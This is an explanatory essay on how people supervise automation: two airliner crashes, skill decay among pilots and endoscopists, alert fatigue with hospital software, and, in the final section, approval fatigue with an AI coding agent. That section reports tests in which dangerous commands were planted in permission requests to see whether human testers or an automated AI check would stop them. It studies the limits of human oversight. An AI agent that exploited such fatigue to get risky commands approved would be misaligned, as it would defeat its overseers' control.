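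All three pilots believed that the autothrottle would maintain the selected speed of 137 knots. The autothrottle has a feature that normally adds power when the speed drops too low, but it doesn't work in HOLD. Cox, who investigated the pilots' actions for the NTSB, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that many other 777 pilots did not know this either. Cox found that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception and that Asiana's training slides left it out. One instructor had taught the exception to his students, including this trainee.

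At 500 feet, the speed was exactly 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path, but it was slowing quickly with its engines still at idle. The speed then stayed below 137 knots for 28 seconds before anyone added power. At about 200 feet, when lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low, the instructor said "It's low." The trainee raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides from the board's meeting on the crash, the instructor called out "speed" and added power at 90 feet and 110 knots. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

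The crew nearly corrected the problem by accident. The autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. The pilots turned off each one at some point, but at least one was always on.

Mode confusion explains why the engines stayed at idle, but not why three pilots let the speed fall for 28 seconds with working instruments in front of them. They expected the autothrottle to control the speed and did not check that it was. This fits the definition of automation complacency, though the NTSB also cites fatigue and a heavy workload. It names the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach as the probable cause, and the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor.

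Asiana accepted that its pilots had failed to monitor the speed but argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed even in HOLD. KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Checking the speed protects pilots against a drop from any cause. Asiana's proposed change would prevent only drops that occur because the autothrottle is in HOLD, but it would work even when the crew was tired.

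### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs those minutes from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

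An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the flight controls switched to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
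|---|---|
| 0:00 | An alarm sounds; the pilot flying says he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:46 | At about 37,500 feet, the stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying applies full power and keeps raising the nose |
| 1:32 | The other copilot takes control; the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
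| 1:37 | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and within seconds the stall warning stops |
| 1:57 | Both copilots say that they have no valid displays |
| About 2:12 | The pilot flying lowers the nose; the stall warning starts again |
| 4:12 | The first ground-proximity warning sounds |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up |

The aircraft did not need quick correction at first. In the BEA's simulation, it rolled gradually to the left without pilot input, but its altitude changed little. The pilot instead raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The other copilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit screens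 showed no clear message about it.

The stall warning sounded without a break for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. Then it stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning depends on the measured angle of attack, which the computers reject as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it. But this flaw can't explain why neither copilot mentioned the warning during the first 54 seconds, and the BEA thinks it was probably already too late to recover by the time the warning stopped.

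The three pilots never agreed on what was wrong. The pilot flying reduced power and tried to extend the speedbrakes, so he may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. The other copilot read out messages, changed the source of the speed data and repeatedly called the captain. The captain had not seen the climb, and when he returned, the aircraft was near its normal cruising height. The copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything.

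The automation may also have misled the pilot flying after it handed over control. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and came back several times, and just before the long stall warning they indicated a climb. The BEA thinks the pilot probably followed them, which would be automation bias, but it can't be sure because the recorder did not capture his display.

### A sudden handoff and a lapse in monitoring

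The Asiana crew failed at the first of the four steps of a rescue. Their instruments worked and the aircraft responded normally, but they did not notice the falling speed in time. The Air France copilots noticed their problem immediately because an alarm sounded, and one of them took the controls within seconds, but they did not understand the situation or choose the right response.

A reminder to check the speed could have saved the Asiana flight, but it would have done little to help the Air France copilots, who knew their speed readings were unreliable. They also had not obviously stopped paying attention beforehand, since they had discussed the turbulence ahead and turned to avoid bad weather about two minutes earlier. An eye-tracking system would probably have classified them as attentive.

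A Level 3 car typically gives its driver several seconds' notice, but the Airbus autopilot gave none. The pilot immediately had to fly by hand at an altitude where the controls need a light touch and where he had never practised manual flying. Like the drivers in Zeeb's experiment who steered into an occupied lane, he acted before he understood what was happening.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief reflex to something sudden and intense, such as the bang of a lightning strike. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, and it lasts longer (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024, *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*). A person who can't resolve the mismatch may feel they have lost control. The Asiana trainee was probably surprised, but not necessarily startled, when his aircraft began to climb.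 The Air France copilots faced both a loud alarm and a situation that made no sense to them.

In a 2026 simulator study, Chen, Landman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that startle and surprise impair people in different ways. Startle causes stress, which interferes with thinking, while surprise uses up mental capacity because the person has to work out what is happening. Fear can prolong the effect of startle. According to *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, a startle in threatening conditions can set off a stress response that worsens while the threat continues.

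The BEA attributes the Air France pilot's first abrupt pull to startle, but finds it much harder to explain why he kept the nose up. An earlier incident suggests that pilots can recover from a startled reaction. In 2003, the speed probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning sounded several times, but each time the crew pushed the nose firmly down. The plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

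Training might help pilots recover from the first shock. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, and the airline KLM developed a short routine for pilots to follow before they start solving a problem, and tried it with 40 airline pilots. The pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average and called out more of what they observed in a simulated flight, but neither result is evidence that they made better decisions. A stronger test could use the design of Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), who had 20 airline pilots recover from a simulated stall both when they expected it and when it surprised them. If a routine like NLR's works, pilots trained in it should recover from the unexpected stall almost as well as from the expected one.

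Such a routine would have suited the Air France flight, where the pilot could have spent several seconds doing almost nothing, but it would not have helped the Asiana crew, who were at 90 feet and had no time for it.

### The flights that did not crash

Flying has become much safer since the early jets, while cockpits have become more automated. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying "Automation has made aviation safer" on the day the agency announced its findings on Asiana 214. A working group on flight-deck automation reached the same conclusion in 2013, according to Cox, but added that pilots sometimes rely on automation too much. Engines, weather forecasts and training have also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from automation.

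Accident reports also give a distorted picture of how pilots handle failures, because crews who save their aircraft are rarely investigated at such length. The BEA's report on Air France 447 is unusual because it also examined crews who survived the same problem. It analysed recorded data from 13 other cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected each time, and every crew kept the aircraft within safe limits. The BEA also compared crews' accounts of 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. That makes 28 events without a crash, so Air France 447 was one in 29, or about 3%. The true share of such events that end in a crash is probably lower, since the BEA left out other known events for lack of information.

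However, the BEA found no sign that any of these 13 crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four had not identified the problem correctly. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and many of the crews who gave accounts thought it was inconsistent with what they saw. The crews mostly kept the aircraft steady or descended until the airspeed readings returned, which never took longer than three minutes and 20 seconds. The Air France copilots' steep climb was therefore unusual, though their failure to diagnose the problem was fairly ordinary.

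Even a 97% success rate would mean three crashes for every 100 such handoffs, so it was worth preventing the handoffs. Airbus and Air France had already decided to fit a different model of speed probe, but the European regulator had chosen not to require the change. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

A falling accident rate is weak evidence of how well pilots take over, because the automation may simply be failing less often. Investigators would need good records of successful rescues to measure how often crews save the aircraft, but the BEA complains that crews often report incidents too vaguely for anyone to learn from them and that the cockpit voice recording is frequently missing.

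## How supervisors lose the skill to intervene

Bainbridge predicted that people who only monitor a machine would lose the skill to take over from it, and the Air France pilot had indeed never practised flying by hand at the altitude where his autopilot disconnected. But disuse is only one reason a supervisor may perform badly without the machine. If the automatic chlorine system at a waterworks breaks down, the operator has to set the dose by hand. An operator who did this every day before the company installed the system may have forgotten how. One who joined later may never have learned. Another may know how but make little effort because they are used to leaving the calculation to the system.

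Each of these problems needs its own test.

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| Skill has decayed | Test the same people without the machine before and after a period of disuse |
| Skill never formed | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the machine, then test them all without it |
| People withhold effort | Compare the same people when they expect the machine's help and when they know they won't get it |

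An operator who was merely withholding effort can recover as soon as it matters, whereas one who has forgotten needs retraining.

### What airline pilots forget

In a 1971 study that comes close to the ideal test for skill decay, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

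*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a simulator. A copilot working for the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

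Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, the group handled the aircraft fairly well without them. As they approached the airport area, they followed 47 of 48 assigned courses and strayed more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes. When the automation was flying, the aircraft strayed that far from one of 48, but the difference was not statistically significant.

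The pilots had much more trouble navigating by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them had practised recently. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

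The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have announced the failure. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings became false, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Of the four steps of a rescue, the pilots were good at noticing the problem but much worse at understanding it and responding.

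This experiment can't show that the pilots' skills had decayed, because nobody had tested them earlier. Diagnosing a false airspeed reading may be harder than holding a course, and some pilots may never have been good at it. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

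The pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was on, and those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots may therefore be able to preserve their navigation skills by closely following what the computer does. But the correlation comes from 16 people, and pilots who are easily distracted may make more errors for other reasons.

### Two landings a month or sixteen

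Long-haul pilots make few landings because their flights are long and several pilots share the work. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared them with short-haul pilots at the same European airline. The airline chose the 126 pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer for such a test.

| Group | Average age | Flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
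|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The design helps separate practice from age because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers but landed about seven times as often.

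The comparison between short-haul and long-haul pilots can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of aircraft type. The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots an A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge this problem in *Stirring the Pot*, a later analysis of the same data, but argue that Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike.

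A pilot who lacks practice can fly outside the legal limits. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that seven of 27 long-haul captains strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. Chance could explain the difference in failures because the groups were small, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers'.

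Pilots may not realise that they have become rusty. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots perform five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence. Haslbeck and colleagues note that these pilots had rated themselves too highly. If airlines wait for pilots to ask for practice, it may therefore come too late.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

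During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

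The doctors' workload and mix of patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

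Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rates did fall most at the two centres where they were initially highest. But regression to the mean should also have raised rates at the weaker centres, and rates fell at all four.

The results with the AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. With it on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. If the software helps, the rate should have risen, unless the workload or the patients had changed in a way that lowered it. The rate could also have fallen because the doctors became less careful, since the software can't mark an adenoma that the doctor never brings into view.

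Even if the AI caused the fall, disuse is an unlikely explanation. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and in the second period they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, which would mean that withholding effort had become a habit. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment tested whether the habit persists once the AI is off.

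Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

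| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI but didn't keep a clear advantage afterwards. The trial can't show whether AI slowed their learning, because it had no comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI.

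In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) spent three years following a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at it from the start improved. Three years is a much better test of lasting skill loss than three months, though a single centre may have unusually good habits. Together, the three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors quickly forget how to find adenomas.

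### Learning with an AI assistant

The evidence that people fail to acquire skills is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All could read instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

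The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

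Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
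| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Programmers who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But they chose how to use it, and more capable or curious people may have been more likely to ask questions. The best score comes from only two people. Researchers would have to assign ways of using the assistant at random to find out whether they affect scores.

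The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so it measured what participants had just learned, not whether they could supervise an AI's code months later. They received a flat fee and were told to work fast, which gave them little reason to learn a library they might never use again. On the other hand, the assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, and programmers had to work out what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to harm learning more, because these agents need less human involvement.

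In this experiment, some programmers lacked skill because they hadn't put in the effort. Those who delegated everything finished first but could explain little of what they had submitted. A company that judged them only by their output would have rated them its best performers.

### Practising without the machine

Supervisors could maintain their skills by doing the work themselves from time to time. Aviation rules already require some recent practice. As Casner and colleagues describe the US rules, a pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly without passengers in good visibility, but a pilot loses the right to fly on instruments after six months without practice. These limits are consistent with the finding that mental skills fade first, but airline pilots easily meet them while automation does most of the flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration therefore urged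 airlines to encourage flying by hand when conditions are suitable.

No study described here establishes how much practice is enough. The mental skills of the trainees in 1971 had declined after four months without practice. Two or three landings a month seem to be too few for precise control, and 16 seem to be enough, but nobody recorded how many of those landings the pilots flew by hand. All the pilots in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues had four simulator sessions a year, but not every long-haul captain stayed within the limits. However, the captains' latest sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

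The type of practice also matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they were still following a computer's guidance. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps instrument skills sharp. They recommend that pilots sometimes fly without either aid and practise navigation and diagnosis more often. An ordinary computer simulation may be enough for practising navigation and diagnosis.

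If a machine does a task better than people do, having them practise without it on real cases leads to worse results. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of US clinics, found that having AI available raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. The same increase in odds would raise the Polish starting rate of 28.4% to about 32.6%. A clinic that switched the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 examinations would then miss adenomas in about four more patients.

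Suppose this practice prevents a fall of six percentage points in unaided detection. The clinic benefits only when the AI is unavailable for some other reason, and it recovers the four lost detections only if that happens in at least

4.2 ÷ 0.06 = 70

of every 1,000 examinations. If the software fails less often than that, switching it off for practice does more harm than good. The calculation is also generous to practice, because the Polish doctors worked without AI almost half the time and their rate still fell. If they had got into the habit of looking less carefully, more days without AI might not have cured it.

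Experts probably give up less by working without AI. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced doctors, found no benefit from AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, another randomised trial, found that AI helped junior doctors, and that most of the extra adenomas it revealed were very small. Junior doctors therefore have the most to learn from working unaided, but doing so also poses the greatest risk to their patients. They could do some of that practice on recorded examinations, where missing an adenoma would not harm a patient.

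## Warnings and approval requests that people stop reading

A supervisor who has kept the skill to intervene still needs to know when to use it. Many systems interrupt with a warning or pause for approval before they act. Each interruption takes attention from other work. If most of them need no action, people learn to dismiss them unread, including the few that matter. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

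Alert fatigue leads people to dismiss warnings they have been shown, as when a doctor clicks away a warning on the screen. It differs from vigilance decrement, in which people miss signals they have to find for themselves. Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospital software, but programmers now face a similar stream of approval requests from AI agents.

### Six false alarms for each real one

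Even a fairly accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a hospital uses software to screen 10,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. The software flags 80% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 160 | 40 | 200 |
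| Does not have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts, or 14%, are real. Doctors get about six false alarms for each patient who has the condition.

Making the software more sensitive would barely help, because the false alarms come from the 9,800 patients without the condition. Even at 100% sensitivity, only 17% of the alerts would be real. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 980 to 98, and 62% of the alerts would be real.

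A high override rate, which is the share of alerts that people dismiss, does not prove alert fatigue. Since 86% of the original alerts are false, a doctor who dismisses 86% of them may be right every time. A doctor who dismisses 86% at random has the same override rate but responds to only about 22 of the 160 real cases. Somebody also has to check which alerts the doctors dismissed.

### Medication alerts

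Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record and warns about allergies, wrong doses or drugs that interact dangerously. The doctor can change the order or override the warning.

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of these alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a review of 16 studies, puts the rate at 90%, even after adjustments that had greatly reduced the number of alerts. The rate can be higher when all types of medication alert are counted. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*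 reports that staff saw 850,672 such alerts in 2023 and overrode 98%.

Many of these overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviews 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or doctors judge overrides against published guidelines. Depending on the study, the assessors considered 63% to 100% of overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but 0% to 95% of overrides of interaction alerts. Assessors within the same study mostly agreed with each other, so the wide range probably reflects differences in hospitals, alerts and criteria.

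Doctors can dismiss most of the alerts that deserve a response even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In intensive care, doctors override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. Out of 100 alerts, they therefore accept about 10, rightly dismiss about 76 and wrongly dismiss about 14. Even if all 10 accepted alerts deserved a response, doctors dismissed about 14 of the 24 that did.

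It is less clear how often a wrong override harms a patient. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, and only five measured clinical outcomes. Doctors often give "will monitor" as their reason for an override, but this doesn't show whether they read the alert or whether anyone monitored the patient afterwards.

### More reminders, fewer responses

Clinicians might ignore alerts because they get too many at once, or because they have seen the same one too often. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about 19% of them. A typical clinician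 also received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit than their colleagues had a 30% lower acceptance rate. About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to be the cause.

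If the extra reminders caused the drop, sending more of them could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. At an acceptance rate of 19.4%, that comes to

3.2 × 0.194 ≈ 0.62 accepted per visit

With one more reminder and a 30% lower rate, the clinician would accept

4.2 × 0.194 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57 per visit

But ignoring reminders may be part of the reason some clinicians received more of them, and more repeats. Reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record, so an ignored reminder was likely to appear again at a later visit. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Baseman and colleagues of public health messages sent by email, fax or text message, which found that the odds of remembering a message's content were 41% lower for each additional message per week. This is also a correlation, so it doesn't establish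 whether the extra messages were the cause.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that individual reminders lost their effect as they became familiar. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six is a small sample, and these clinicians received thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been tired of them when the study began. In an earlier study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

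### A sepsis warning used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

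The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model set off alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, and most of those patients were already getting timely antibiotics. The model identified 183 who were not, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic and the researchers disagreed about how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

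Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. The study compared the two versions by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the four systems, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92.

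The new version still produces mostly false alarms. The table shows its results when each health system sets its alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
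| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were real than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Hospitals can't tell from the model's accuracy alone how many false alarms their staff will get.

The figures in the table count each patient once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If a high score counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. If a hospital suppressed repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, staff would get far fewer alerts, but most would still be false.

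The warnings may still be useful. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients benefited. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Does sending fewer alerts help?

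The obvious remedy is to remove alerts that seldom matter. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate would have fallen even if the pharmacists had read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before. Suppose they accept 7 of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removes 50 that they always override. They still accept 7, now out of 50, so the override rate is 86%.

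A better test is whether patients receive fewer dangerous drug combinations. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, describes a trial that measured this in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different, randomly assigned times to software that warned only about high-risk interactions. Doctors then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

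This trial is the best evidence here that well-chosen alerts change what doctors do. It is weaker evidence that reducing the number of alerts helps, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. Doctors in the other four went from no alerts to a few, so some of the improvement may come from having any alerts at all.

Hospitals can also keep the less important alerts but make them less intrusive, so that only the most serious ones interrupt the doctor. The evidence for such tiered alerts is thinner. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that studies at single hospitals have found them feasible.

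### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands that delete files or change settings on a company's servers. By default, it used to ask the user for permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention, which the company calls "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

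Users were much more critical of Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that people consider requests that are infrequent and concern the direction of the work. But most commands are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

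To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding projects set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that uses an AI model to decide whether a command may run.

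| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers would have added little as a backup to auto mode. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed (about 5%), so using both checks would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

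Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the difference.

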